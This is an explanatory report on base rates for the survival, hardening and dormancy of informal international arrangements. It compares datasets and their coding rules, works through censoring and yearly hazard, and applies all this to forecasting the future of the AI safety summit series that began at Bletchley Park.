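# How long informal international arrangements last: base rates for forecasting AI safety coordination

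## What informal international arrangements are and why states use them

An informal international arrangement is coordination between states without a legally binding agreement. Governments meet at intervals, issue a joint declaration or adopt a voluntary code, without parliamentary ratification. Examples include the Group of Twenty (G20), whose leaders discuss the world economy, and the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets standards. Vabulas and Snidal (2011) explain in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* that the committee's standards have no legal force and take effect in a country only when it writes them into its own rules.

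The earliest informal arrangement that Vabulas and Snidal (2020) found for *Cooperation under Autonomy* is the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers managed the aftermath of the Napoleonic Wars from 1815. Such arrangements stayed rare until the 1980s. In *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, Manulak and Snidal (2020) count 27 informal bodies in 1990 and over 140 some three decades later, while the number of formal organizations founded by treaty rose only from 320 to 340. Most of what governments have agreed about AI safety since 2023 is also informal, so predicting the future of that cooperation requires knowing how such arrangements usually fare.

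### Treaties, informal bodies and pledges

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty, in essence, as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Governments usually have to ratify a treaty, often with a vote in the legislature, and a state that breaks one commits a legal wrong. A non-binding agreement can contain the same promises. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) note in *The Concept of Legalization* that a conference declaration and a treaty could have the same substance and still be very different instruments. A state that abandons the declaration may lose some reputation, but it breaks no law.

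Some informal arrangements, such as the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), are bodies whose members keep meeting. The United States launched the PSI in 2003 to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. It has no legal status, secretariat or headquarters, and each government decides case by case whether to join an exercise. Vabulas and Snidal report that its membership has grown sevenfold and credit it with significant seizures. But Abbott and Faude (2020) note in *Low-Cost Institutions* that because states created the informal PSI instead of modifying the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, they gained no authority to stop such cargoes on the high seas.

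A pledge is a non-binding declaration, code or commitment that doesn't need an organization to support it. In November 2023, at a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It describes the risks of the most capable AI systems and states an intention to work together on them, but it doesn't create a legal duty or an organization.

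Bodies and pledges often go together, since ministers who meet every year tend to issue a declaration every year. A forecaster still has to treat them separately, because a body ends roughly when its members stop meeting, and a pledge has no meetings. Its text can stay on a government website for decades after everyone has stopped acting on it.

Vabulas and Snidal's working definition of an informal body is a group of three or more states, represented by people senior enough to make political commitments, that share explicit expectations without a treaty and meet repeatedly without a secretariat. These features are all matters of degree. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering has a secretariat but no treaty, and the Eurogroup of finance ministers has had a treaty since 2009 but no secretariat.

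### Why governments avoid treaties

In the classic account, *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson argues that governments choose informal agreements to act quickly and quietly, to avoid the political obstacles of ratification, and to keep the freedom to modify or renounce a promise. A treaty makes a promise more credible because it publicly stakes the nation's reputation, and informal agreements appeal to governments because they stake less of it. Even important matters can be settled informally, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

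Governments give up clarity when they use informal arrangements. In 1981 the US State Department announced that the United States would not undercut SALT II, an arms treaty it had never ratified, as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. President Reagan took more than a year to confirm the promise, kept criticizing the treaty, and left it unclear which parts the United States would observe. Lipson's category is wider than the one this report uses. It includes oral deals and detailed executive agreements, some of which lawyers regard as binding, so his reasons explain why governments avoid ratification at least as well as they explain why governments avoid legally binding commitments.

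Lipson treats informality as a single choice. Abbott and colleagues split it into three dials that states can turn separately. *Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds. *Precision* is how exactly the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. *Delegation* is how much authority states hand to third parties to interpret and apply the rules or to resolve disputes. Their own examples show how freely the settings combine:

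| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven (G7) | Low | Low | Low |

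The Bletchley Declaration belongs with the G7 in the bottom row. It could move up without becoming law if later declarations were more precise but still not legally binding, and a forecaster who watched only for treaties would miss that change. Arrangements can also move in either direction. States went from the vague ozone convention to the detailed Montreal Protocol in two years, but they moved the other way when they abandoned fixed exchange rates for floating ones. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether international rules become more legalized over time.

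Charles Roger, another political scientist, traces informality to politics inside governments, arguing in *The Origins of Informality* (2020) that bureaucrats in powerful states embrace informal bodies to protect their autonomy and that politicians use them to bypass domestic opponents. In an earlier paper, *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2016), Roger argues that political departments tend to like treaties because signing one looks impressive at home and binds the next government. Independent agencies such as securities regulators tend to dislike treaties because ratification gives legislators and diplomats a say in the agencies' work. A department that would prefer a treaty will settle for something informal if too many domestic players could veto the treaty. When states disagree about the form, the one with the most bargaining power prevails.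 There was little disagreement over the Basel Committee, since the central banks and regulators that dominated the field all wanted to keep their freedom of action.

Power also affects which forum a state wants to use. Daugirdas and Linos (2023, *Harvard National Security Journal*) describe powerful Western states that had tired of being outvoted by developing countries in formal organizations and found their bureaucracies rigid and expensive.

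Roger tested the rival explanations on 90 organizations that 25 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, created between 1950 and 2005. The probability of an informal design rose by about 20 percent with a one-standard-deviation increase in the role of independent agencies in the negotiations (roughly the step from an average case to a fairly high one), and by about 13 percent with the same increase in domestic veto players. Uncertainty about the future and the need for speed, two standard reasons for informality, had no detectable effect, and a need for secrecy was associated with formal rather than informal design.

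That secrecy result is hard to reconcile with Vabulas and Snidal's data, in which 32 percent of informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4 percent of formal organizations. Roger's result does not rule out secrecy as a motive, because his sample contains only bodies that OECD states founded among themselves and his measure of secrecy relies on issue areas and keywords in a yearbook. He also found that states were less likely to choose an informal body when they had more to gain by breaking the rules. This finding fits expectations better, and it matters for agreements between rivals.

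### Two expectations about durability

Most of these accounts share the idea that informal arrangements require little from states. Abbott and Faude's longer article, *Choosing Low-Cost Institutions in Global Governance*, argues that informal bodies and similar institutions are relatively easy to create, operate, change and leave. Being easy to leave suggests that they should be fragile, but being easy to operate and change suggests that they should last.

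Informal bodies can be fragile because a government that tires of one can stop sending people. It faces no withdrawal procedure, and the body has no staff whose jobs depend on its survival. Research on formal organizations gives this some support. *Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) analysed the survival of 150 formal organizations between 1815 and 2014 and found that only the size of the secretariat significantly predicted death. Organizations with large bureaucracies coped well with outside pressure. If this pattern also holds for informal bodies, those with no secretariat should be the first to end.

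Abbott and Faude argue that "low-cost institutions" cannot provide binding rules or strong monitoring and enforcement, and so cannot handle problems in which states need highly credible commitments to stop them from defecting. Verdier (2015), in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, however, models the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both do better if both comply than if both cheat. Verdier finds that informal governance can survive mild versions of this problem when states have outside options, meaning alternatives to the arrangement.

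Informal arrangements may last because someone has to want to end them, and few governments will bother to end a meeting that takes up a few days of a minister's year. Members can also change an arrangement's purpose without renegotiating a text. The leaders who met at Rambouillet in 1975 planned a single summit, and it became the G7. France, Germany and Poland founded the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to help with reconciliation, and ten years later they were using it to support Poland's entry into the European Union.

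Vabulas and Snidal firmly support this view. Of the 149 informal bodies in their data, 19 (13 percent) had died without a replacement by 2017. They compare this with the formal organizations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2018), where 178 of 528 (34 percent) had died. They acknowledge that the comparison favors informal bodies, most of which are younger and have had less time to die. Survival is also a weak measure of success. According to IBEI, the Barcelona institute where Roger wrote his 2020 book, he concludes that informality let the number of institutions grow while their quality declined.

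Both expectations may well be right about different arrangements. Participants have little reason to leave a yearly meeting where officials compare notes, but parties to a promise to hold back from something profitable or militarily useful have a reason to leave every year. The figures from Vabulas and Snidal describe bodies, so they are weak evidence about promises of that kind.

### Base rate, reference class and hazard

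Choosing between the two expectations requires counting past cases. Suppose a woman joins a new book club and wonders whether it will still be meeting in two years. The library has a list of 20 book clubs that people in the town started between two and ten years ago. Those 20 are her **reference class**, the set of past cases she judges similar enough to learn from. Six of them folded within two years, so the **base rate** of folding in that time is 30 percent. That is her estimate of the chance that her club will fold within two years, before she accounts for its unusually keen organizer.

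The **hazard** is the chance that a club still running at the start of a year folds during that year. If four of the 20 clubs folded in their first year, the hazard for that year was 20 percent. If two of the remaining 16 folded in their second year, the hazard was 12.5 percent. Working year by year compares young and old clubs fairly, which comparing 13 percent with 34 percent does not. The same method can measure the yearly chance of other events, such as an informal body acquiring a treaty.

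AI arrangements are a few years old at most, so forecasters can learn very little from their history. Forecasters can start from a base rate drawn from similar cases, then adjust it up or down for details of the latest summit, such as who came and who refused to sign. Without a record of similar cases, they can't know how much weight those details deserve.

Roger, Snidal and Vabulas (2023) argue in *The Importance of Rational Institutionalism* that informal international bodies share enough properties to form a class, even if each is a product of its own moment, and that an observer can only recognize what is unique about one by comparing it with others. This is a sound defence of comparison in general, but it leaves open which class an AI arrangement belongs to. That choice can change the estimate of how long the arrangement will last a good deal. A summit series resembles the G7 in some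 respects, while a promise not to build a dangerous system is more like arms control.

### Four fates, and a condition that hides among them

An informal arrangement may stay informal, as the G7 has for half a century, or it may harden by gaining a binding treaty, a permanent secretariat or both. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a Cold War forum, hardened when it became the OSCE. Vabulas and Snidal compare the process to early English football, when London clubs met to agree on common rules and then needed a standing Football Association to end the arguments. They do not think informal arrangements naturally harden. Formalizing can damage an arrangement that works, and some members may favour an informal body because it blocks a formal one.

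The third possibility is that another institution replaces or absorbs the arrangement, as when the League of Nations took over the Conference of Ambassadors, an interwar body. Such handovers are common, at least among large formal organizations. In *Governance Abhors a Vacuum*, Dijkstra and colleagues (2023) examined 26 major organizations that had ended and found legal, institutional or material continuity with a successor in 21. The fourth possibility is death, meaning that the arrangement ends and no successor carries on its work.

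Dormancy is harder to detect because a dormant arrangement, which exists in name but does little or nothing, looks the same in most records as one that has stayed informal and active. For example, relations within the Weimar Triangle cooled after Poland's 2015 election, and German Chancellor Angela Merkel tried to revive the group in 2018, but a list of foundings and dissolutions would show no change in those years.

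## Deciding what counts as an ending

Governments usually announce a new international body, but they often say nothing when they abandon one. Researchers therefore have to decide which periods of silence, mergers and name changes count as endings. Their decisions can halve the share of organizations that appear to have ended.

### Five ways for an organization to end

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's own list covers 561 formal organizations founded between 1815 and 2005, of which 218 (39 percent) no longer existed in 2015. The lower figure that Vabulas and Snidal took from her article comes from Correlates of War, an older academic database that she corrected and extended. She sorted the endings by how they came about:

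| Type of ending | What happens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | A new organization with a clearly different membership or mandate takes over, as the UN's refugee agency did from the International Refugee Organization in 1952 | 61 |
| Dissolution | The members agree to end it, as with the Warsaw Pact in 1991 | 58 |
| Desuetude | The members stop using it but never formally close it | 48 |
| Merger or absorption | It joins with another organization or becomes part of one, as when two European space bodies formed the European Space Agency in 1975 | 40 |
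| Expiry | Its founding treaty runs out, as with the European Coal and Steel Community in 2002 | 4 |

These add up to 211, which leaves seven endings without a type. In 101 cases (the successions and mergers), another organization took up at least some of the work. Excluding those leaves 110 to 117 deaths, about 20 percent of the 561.

The definition also affects which organizations look fragile. Security organizations had the highest risk of ending in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's analysis, but the result was statistically significant only when she counted organizations with successors as survivors.

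Debre and Dijkstra use three categories. An organization is *replaced* if its operations pass to a newly founded institution with a similar mandate, membership or headquarters. It is *integrated* if they pass to an institution that already exists, as when the Schengen Agreement on open borders became part of the European Union in 1999. It is *dead* if it has stopped functioning without being replaced or integrated. Of their 150 formal organizations, 89 were alive in 2014, 36 were dead, 16 had been replaced and 9 had been integrated. Applying these stricter distinctions, they changed 19 of the codings they had taken from Correlates of War.

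The full Correlates of War list shows a similar gap between the broad and narrow definitions. Dijkstra and colleagues give the broad count, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre 2022) gives the narrow one.

| Data on formal organizations | Total | Ended in any way | Ended without a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 | 218 (39%) | 110 to 117 (about 20%) |
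| Debre and Dijkstra's sample | 150 | 61 (41%) | 36 (24%) |
| Correlates of War | 534 | 200 (37%) | 140 (26%) |

Vabulas and Snidal compared formal organizations with informal bodies but defined one group more broadly than the other, so part of the difference between the groups comes from the definitions.

### Deciding whether there is a successor

Researchers often disagree about whether an organization has a successor. Dijkstra and colleagues compared Correlates of War with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data and found that they differ on one-fifth of terminated organizations. For example, Correlates of War lists the League of Nations as replaced, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data list it as dead, although her article mentions the League as an example of an organization with a successor.

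The League of Nations can defensibly be coded either as having died or as having been succeeded by the United Nations. The UN Charter does not mention the League, so under a strict legal test there was no succession. But the League's members named the UN in the resolution that dissolved their organization, and the UN inherited the League's Geneva headquarters and about 200 of its officials. In 2022, Dijkstra and Debre counted the League as dead because the UN had a different mandate, membership and location. A year later, they and a third colleague placed it among organizations that partly live on.

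In that later paper, they scored continuity by degrees. An organization gets up to three points for the survival of its functions, institutional structure and legal basis, and up to three more for its property, its staff and a full transfer of assets. By this measure, nine of their 26 major organizations had full replacements and 12 partly survived.

Informal bodies rarely have property or staff to hand over, so half of this scheme is of little use for them. The test for functions still works, which is whether another institution has taken over the work and covers most of the original members.

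### Ten years of silence

Most formal organizations end through an explicit decision. Informal bodies are more likely to become inactive without one, so researchers have to decide how many years of inactivity count as an ending, usually ten. Under the Correlates of War rule, an organization has ended after ten consecutive years without a plenary meeting or other evident activity, even if it still exists on paper. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni kept the rule because she found that most organizations inactive for more than ten years stayed inactive.

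Vabulas and Snidal apply the same rule to informal bodies when institutional histories give no clear end date. If a body has not met for ten years, they use the date of its last meeting. Their data stop in 2017, so a body that last met in 2010 is not counted as ended. When they shortened the wait to five years, the share of informal bodies counted as ended rose from 13 to 18 percent, or about eight more of the 149.

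Some of those eight may only have paused. Vabulas and Snidal note in their codebook that informal bodies sometimes stop for a long time and resume when conditions improve. A five-year rule detects endings sooner than a ten-year rule, but it also mistakes more pauses for endings.

AI summits have existed for less than ten years. If governments had never met again after Bletchley Park in November 2023, the ten-year rule would not have counted the summits as ended until November 2033. Anyone who wants an answer sooner needs a shorter rule and a base rate from data that use the same rule. A forecast that counts five years of inactivity as an ending should start from the 18 percent.

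### Disputed dates and changed names

Even a famous body's end date can be disputed. Some historians think the Concert of Europe was over by 1822 or 1823. It had certainly ended by 1914, when Austria-Hungary and Germany refused a British proposal for a conference on the July crisis. Vabulas and Snidal chose 1856, the end of the Crimean War, as the closest thing to a consensus. Depending on the end date, the Concert lasted about 8, 41 or 99 years. Vabulas and Snidal call it their most complicated case. It is also one of only three informal bodies they found from the nineteenth century, so any average for that period depends heavily on the date they chose.

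A change of name can make one body look like several. The G22, which met in 1998, gave way to the G33 in 1999 and then to the G20. Vabulas and Snidal put all three in one record, as they do with bodies that deal with the same general issues, share some members and do not exist at the same time. Separate records would show two groups that ended soon after they began and one that survived.

The political scientist Julia Gray made the opposite choice in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), her study of economic organizations. She lists successive versions of similar organizations separately, including five that Central Asian governments went through in about twenty years. The average lifespan on her list is 19 years, and it would be longer if she had merged the versions.

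### Organizations that exist but do little

Gray was mainly interested in organizations that had stopped achieving much but that nobody had closed. Using data from 1948 to 2013, she classified, year by year, 70 organizations meant to promote free trade among their members.

Gray measured activity by whether the organization had met that year, according to the *Yearbook of International Organizations* and *Keesing's*, a digest of world news. She measured output by subtracting the trade predicted by a gravity model from actual trade. This model, the standard tool for predicting trade between two countries, uses the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared border or language. She took a shortfall as a sign that something, possibly political barriers, was holding cooperation back.

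An organization counted as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It counted as a "zombie" if it was active but its members traded less than predicted. It counted as dead if the *Yearbook* left it out or listed it as inactive, regardless of how much its members traded. About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent zombies and 10 percent dead. These seem to be shares of all yearly observations, not of the 70 organizations, because an organization could change category from year to year. If so, organizations were zombies in about four in ten of the years in which they still existed.

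Trade is a rough measure of what an organization does. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Gray acknowledges that her measure misses such changes of mission. Her 38 percent figure doesn't apply directly to informal bodies, because the organizations she studied had secretariats, which can keep an office open after governments have lost interest. An informal body has no office, so it is more likely to go dormant by skipping meetings or holding ones that produce nothing.

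Dormant organizations can revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a trade organization of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency. Algerian officials tried to restart it with a summit in 2001, but Morocco's foreign minister stayed away and the meeting collapsed. The members next met in full in 2012, after the Arab Spring. Gray classifies the union as a "zombie" from 1994 and as alive again in 2013. Under the ten-year rule, applied to full meetings, it would have counted as dead in 2004.

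Dijkstra and Debre nevertheless count the union as dead, although its secretariat was still operating, on the grounds that it had not met since 2007. That date is hard to reconcile with a full meeting in 2012 unless the two studies counted meetings at different levels.

*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) offers a newer framework with four states: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. An analyst compares an organization's meetings and output with those of its own recent past. If both hold steady or grow, the state is life. Steady meetings with falling output suggest stagnation, growing output of a new kind suggests change, and a lasting fall in both meetings and output suggests decline. More meetings without more output could mean either empty routine or preparation for a renegotiation, and an analyst may have to watch for several periods to tell which.

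Gray also argues that dormancy can be useful, because an idle organization preserves legal authority and institutional memory at little expense until politics change. Her example is the body that coordinated Marshall Plan aid in Europe. It kept meeting in the late 1950s after the aid had wound down, though it produced less and less, and its members used the meetings to turn it into the OECD in 1961. Gray treats this as a change in a continuing organization, while Debre and Dijkstra code it as a replacement, which they classify as a type of failure.

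### Writing a forecast question with a clear answer

Forecasters can avoid most of these disputes by defining an ending before they estimate anything. They first need an observable sign that the arrangement is still active. For an informal body this is usually a meeting, and the question should say who has to attend and at what level, since ambiguity on this point probably caused the confusion over the Arab Maghreb Union. For a pledge, the sign has to be something else, such as a published progress report. The length of inactivity that counts as an ending should fit the body's normal schedule. Two missed meetings in a row are a bad sign for an annual summit, but a similar gap means nothing for a group like the Concert of Europe that met only when needed.

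The question also needs a rule for new names and mergers. Vabulas and Snidal's test works well for names. It treats a renamed body as the same one if it covers broadly the same issues, keeps some of the same members, and does not overlap in time with the old version. For mergers, the forecaster can ask whether another institution has taken over the work and includes most of the original members. The rule should also cover a body that gains a treaty or a secretariat, because that ends its informality but not the cooperation.

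Finally, a forecasting question should name its sources and set two dates, one by which the event must happen and a later one for checking the sources. Informal bodies leave few records, and Vabulas and Snidal warn that their own data may over-represent those with a larger online presence. Finding no record of a meeting is therefore weak evidence that none took place, so the question should name a second source in case the first doesn't cover the event.

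"Will the AI safety summits survive?" fails on all these points. Two people could agree about everything that will happen in the next few years and still give different answers. A better version would be:

> Between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2029, will a national government host a meeting on AI that it publicly describes as part of the summit series that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with ministers or heads of government from at least 15 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration? If so, the answer is "yes", even if the series has a new name, treaty or secretariat. If there is no such meeting, but another international body has announced that it is taking over the series' work and at least 15 of those 28 countries belong to it, the answer is "absorbed". Otherwise, the answer is "no". Attendance is judged by the host government's list of participants, or by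 reports from Reuters or Agence France-Presse if the host has not published a list by 31 March 2030.

Fifteen is a bare majority of the original 28, so the threshold prevents a few loyal governments from continuing the series in name only. The two-year window allows for a delayed or skipped summit. This question measures only whether governments keep meeting. Forecasters worried about dormancy should also ask whether the participants will issue a joint statement with at least one new commitment, and those interested in cooperation between rivals should ask whether the United States and China will both send a minister.

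## Choosing the data to count from

A forecaster needs a list of past cases, and four datasets could supply one. Vabulas and Snidal's IIGO 2.0 covers informal intergovernmental organizations. Roger compiled a broader list of informal bodies for his 2020 book, and Roger and Rowan's *Analyzing international organizations* (2021) added yearly records of which states belonged to each one. Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)* covers formal organizations, which serve as a comparison group. Oliver Westerwinter's dataset covers public-private initiatives. *Related projects*, a web page describing his data, defines these as institutions in which governments or intergovernmental organizations work with companies and civil society groups.

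| Dataset | What it admits | Cases | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIGO 2.0 | Groups of three or more states with high-level participants, no treaty and no secretariat | 149 | 1815–2017 |
| Roger and Rowan | Organizations that states founded on a non-binding agreement, with or without a secretariat | 260 | 1925–2010 |
| Correlates of War | Organizations with a treaty and at least three member states | 534 | 1815–2014 |
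| Westerwinter | Initiatives that bring governments or intergovernmental organizations together with business and civil society | 636 | 1885–2017 |

All four periods end before the first AI summit. Correlates of War released its current version in July 2019, and a software package updated in June 2026 still uses it (CRAN, *Access the Intergovernmental Organizations ('IGO') Database*, 2026). Roger and Rowan are extending their records to 2025 and offer a pre-release version on request. For now, base rates from these datasets cover only the years before the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they would miss any rise since then in how often international bodies end.

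### IIGO 2.0 and the rank of the people in the room

Vabulas and Snidal started from the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a directory of non-profit international organizations, and kept the entries that met their definition. They then searched diplomatic sources and lists of alliances and global summits, followed references from one body to the next, and asked experts. They also published a list of more than 230 bodies that nearly qualified, with a reason for rejecting each, which helps a forecaster see how Vabulas and Snidal would classify a new case.

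Their strictest rule is that senior representatives must regularly take part in at least some of the meetings. Central bank governors are senior enough, but bank supervisors are not, so Vabulas and Snidal leave out the International Conference of Banking Supervisors. The same rule probably excludes the Basel Committee, and it certainly excludes networks of officials who deal only with technical or administrative questions.

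They also leave out two-country forums, initiatives that one state runs (such as China's Belt and Road Forum) and blocs inside formal organizations (such as the Friends of Fish in the World Trade Organization). They exclude any series of conferences with a specific and temporary purpose, such as the nineteenth-century conferences on the international monetary system. This last exclusion makes informal bodies look more durable, because the list contains only those that governments meant to keep going.

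The dataset records only a few facts about each body, including its issue area, its start and end years, and whether its members are neighbours. It gives the number of members for only one year, either 2017 or the year the body ended or became formal, so a forecaster can't use it to learn whether members usually leave before a body ends.

### Roger's data and the founding agreement

Roger mainly checks whether the founding agreement legally binds its members, looking for an explicit statement or for wording such as "should" instead of "shall". His list includes bodies with secretariats and bodies whose members are ministries or agencies. To count as an organization, a body needs its own identity, regular meetings, and committees or common procedures for making decisions. This excludes one-off conferences and most networks of regulators.

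These choices greatly change the count of informal bodies. Roger counted 179 in 2005. *Informal Governance in World Politics*, which relied on Vabulas and Snidal to identify informal bodies, counted only 82 in 2014. Manulak and Snidal counted over 140 around 2020, but their figure probably includes bodies that had already ended or become formal, since only 94 of the 149 in IIGO 2.0 were still informal in 2017.

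Roger and Rowan have yearly membership records for 244 of their 260 bodies, so a forecaster can see when states joined and left. Their list is also better than IIGO 2.0 for studying survival, because a body that acquires a secretariat stays on it and its later history still counts. IIGO 2.0 no longer classes such a body as informal.

Roger also recorded when bodies ended, which could provide a second death rate for informal bodies. A forecaster has to count those endings in the data file, because the shares quoted in the articles are too rough to calculate them from. Roger and Rowan estimate that informal bodies made up about 40 percent of active organizations in 2010, while *The New Terrain of Global Governance* (Roger and Rowan 2023) gives one-third. If about 300 formal organizations were active at the time, the first share implies that 60 of 260 informal bodies had ended, or 23 percent,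 and the second implies 110, or 42 percent. The forecaster would also have to separate deaths from mergers and successions before comparing the result with the 13 percent from IIGO 2.0.

### One forum with three classifications

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies, began in 1989 with a non-binding agreement and opened a permanent secretariat in Singapore in 1993. Roger's list counts it as an informal body that has survived since 1989. Under the rules of IIGO 2.0, it could have counted as informal only until 1993, when the secretariat made it a formal body. Correlates of War lists it as a formal organization, although Roger and Rowan point out that states did not found it by treaty.

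Roger and Rowan found over 30 bodies without a founding treaty on the Correlates of War list, including the Nordic Council and the OSCE. They excluded them from their count of formal organizations, and anyone comparing formal and informal organizations should do the same. Even if 30 such bodies all still existed, removing them would raise the share of formal organizations that had ended only from 37 to about 40 percent.

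The OSCE also affects counts of hardening, because Vabulas and Snidal record that it gained both a treaty and a secretariat, while Roger and Rowan classify it as informal. A forecaster who counts only new treaties as hardening will get a different total from each dataset.

### Using the comparison group

*IGO codebook v2.1*, the guide to an earlier version of the Correlates of War data, explains that the list omits organizations created by other organizations because they are not independent of their parents. The World Food Programme is one example. Roger and Rowan note that some scholars believe such offshoots make up the vast majority of active international organizations. The 534 organizations are therefore a fair sample of those that states create by treaty, but a poor guide to what happens to a new UN programme.

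Correlates of War has one row per organization for every fifth year until 1965 and one for every year after that. A forecaster who counts each row as one year will overstate an organization's yearly chance of ending about fivefold for the period before 1965. According to *igo_year_format3*, a guide to the yearly file, the file also lists each organization's start and end dates, which give the correct number of years.

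### The deaths that nobody recorded

All of these datasets are likely to miss organizations that ended quickly. A group of ministers that meets three times and then stops may leave one communiqué and a dead web page, while a group that has met for 30 years appears in directories, histories and the documents of other organizations. Secretive bodies are hard to find even when they last. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their list may overrepresent bodies that are well established, have many members or come from developed countries.

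If IIGO 2.0 missed 20 bodies that died young, the true death rate would be 23 percent (39 of 169) instead of 13. About 27 missing deaths would raise the rate to 26 percent, the share of formal organizations on the Correlates of War list that ended without a successor. That list is probably missing some deaths too, but a treaty leaves a written record even when the organization it creates soon fails.

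The error is greatest for young bodies, and AI arrangements are all young. Suppose five of the 19 recorded deaths happened within five years of founding. The chance of dying that early would appear to be about 3 percent, but including the 20 missing cases would raise it to about 15 percent.

The bodies missing from IIGO 2.0 make its recorded death rate too low only if they died more often than the recorded ones. They probably did, because a body that lasts longer has more chances to be noticed, but nobody knows how large the difference is. Some obscure informal bodies are still alive, and leaving them out pushes the recorded rate up. If IIGO 2.0 missed 40 living bodies as well as the 20 dead ones, the true death rate would be 19 percent.

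Comparing two lists is a common way to estimate how many cases both have missed. If two people search independently and find mostly the same cases, there are probably few left to find. The method works badly here because the three lists, by Roger, by Vabulas and Snidal, and by the Correlates of War researchers, all relied on the *Yearbook*. A body that never appeared there could easily be missing from all three, so close agreement between them would not show that they are complete.

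The simplest remedy is to calculate the base rate twice, once from the recorded deaths and once with 20 early deaths added, and treat the results as a range. Neither figure may suit a body that has met only once. IIGO 2.0 requires recurrent meetings and Roger requires regular ones, so a planned series that collapsed after its first meeting is unlikely to appear in either dataset.

### Matching an arrangement to a dataset

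A forecaster can choose among the datasets by checking an arrangement's features in this order:

1. Do its members meet repeatedly? If the arrangement is only a text, it is a pledge, and these datasets do not cover it.
2. Who created it? If another international organization did, as when the UN General Assembly sets up a panel, the three datasets of intergovernmental bodies do not fit. The forecaster needs a list of such offshoots, which the political scientist Tana Johnson has studied using the *Yearbook*.
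3. Do companies and civil society groups take part alongside governments? If so, use Westerwinter's data.
4. How many states belong? IIGO 2.0 and Correlates of War both require at least three, so a dialogue between only the United States and China fits neither.
5. Does it rest on a treaty? If so, use Correlates of War.
6. If there is no treaty, who attends, and is there a permanent secretariat? Use IIGO 2.0 for ministers or leaders who meet without a secretariat. Use Roger's data for agencies, or for any body with a secretariat, as long as it meets his test for an organization.

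The AI summit series fits IIGO 2.0 because ministers attend, a different government hosts each time, and there is neither a treaty nor a permanent secretariat. The Global Forum on Migration and Development, which Vabulas and Snidal use to illustrate their rules, has a similar structure. Developed and developing countries take turns chairing and hosting it, and a small support unit in Geneva helps with logistics. The summits are also a normal size for the dataset, since the average informal body has 24 members and 28 countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

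A network of government AI safety institutes does not fit IIGO 2.0, because the people who meet run technical agencies and can't make broad political commitments for their governments. It fits Roger's data only if it has definite members, a structure of committees or officers, and agreed rules for making decisions. A forecaster can check the network's founding document for these. If they are missing, a better reference class may be the networks of national officials that Abbott, Kauffmann and Lee counted in 2018. According to Westerwinter and colleagues, that count found 15 networks from before 1990 and 116 created since. These are counts of foundings, so calculating a death rate would require finding out what became of each network.

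Safety commitments by AI companies are the loosest match. Westerwinter's data suit them when governments, companies and civil society groups jointly run the scheme. If companies only sign a list of promises at a summit, the government is little more than a host and there may be no continuing institution. The subject matter differs too. Westerwinter and colleagues report that about 55 percent of public-private initiatives deal with the environment and 46 percent with development (one initiative can cover several issues), while far fewer deal with security or technical matters. *Related projects* says the data cover scope, functions, membership and design but doesn't mention end dates, so a forecaster should check for those before planning to calculate a death rate.

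It is usually better to start with the full dataset and use the cases most like the one being forecast as a check, because a subset may contain too few deaths to give a stable rate. For example, about 48 of the 149 bodies in IIGO 2.0 deal mainly with security. If these died at the average rate, there would be only about six deaths among them, and reclassifying one disputed case would change the share that died by two percentage points. If an arrangement nearly fits two datasets, such as a summit series about to acquire a secretariat, it is better to calculate a base rate from each.

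## Turning the counts into yearly rates

Vabulas and Snidal report that 13 percent of informal bodies had died by 2017. That share can't be used as a forecast because it doesn't cover a fixed length of time. If all the bodies had begun only a year earlier, almost none would have died yet, however fragile they were. The 94 bodies that were still informal in 2017 had existed for only 19 years on average, and nobody knew how much longer they would last.

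### Censoring, exposure and hazard

Statisticians call this gap in knowledge **censoring**. It arises because observation stops while many cases are still going. In the book club example, four of 20 clubs folded in their first year. Suppose that six of the 16 survivors had just reached their first anniversary, so the library could follow only the other ten through a second year. If two of those ten folded, the hazard in the second year was 20 percent, as in the first, and the chance of surviving both years was 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Dividing the six closures by all 20 clubs would suggest that 70 percent survive, which is too high because it assumes that the six clubs the library could not follow all survived a second year.

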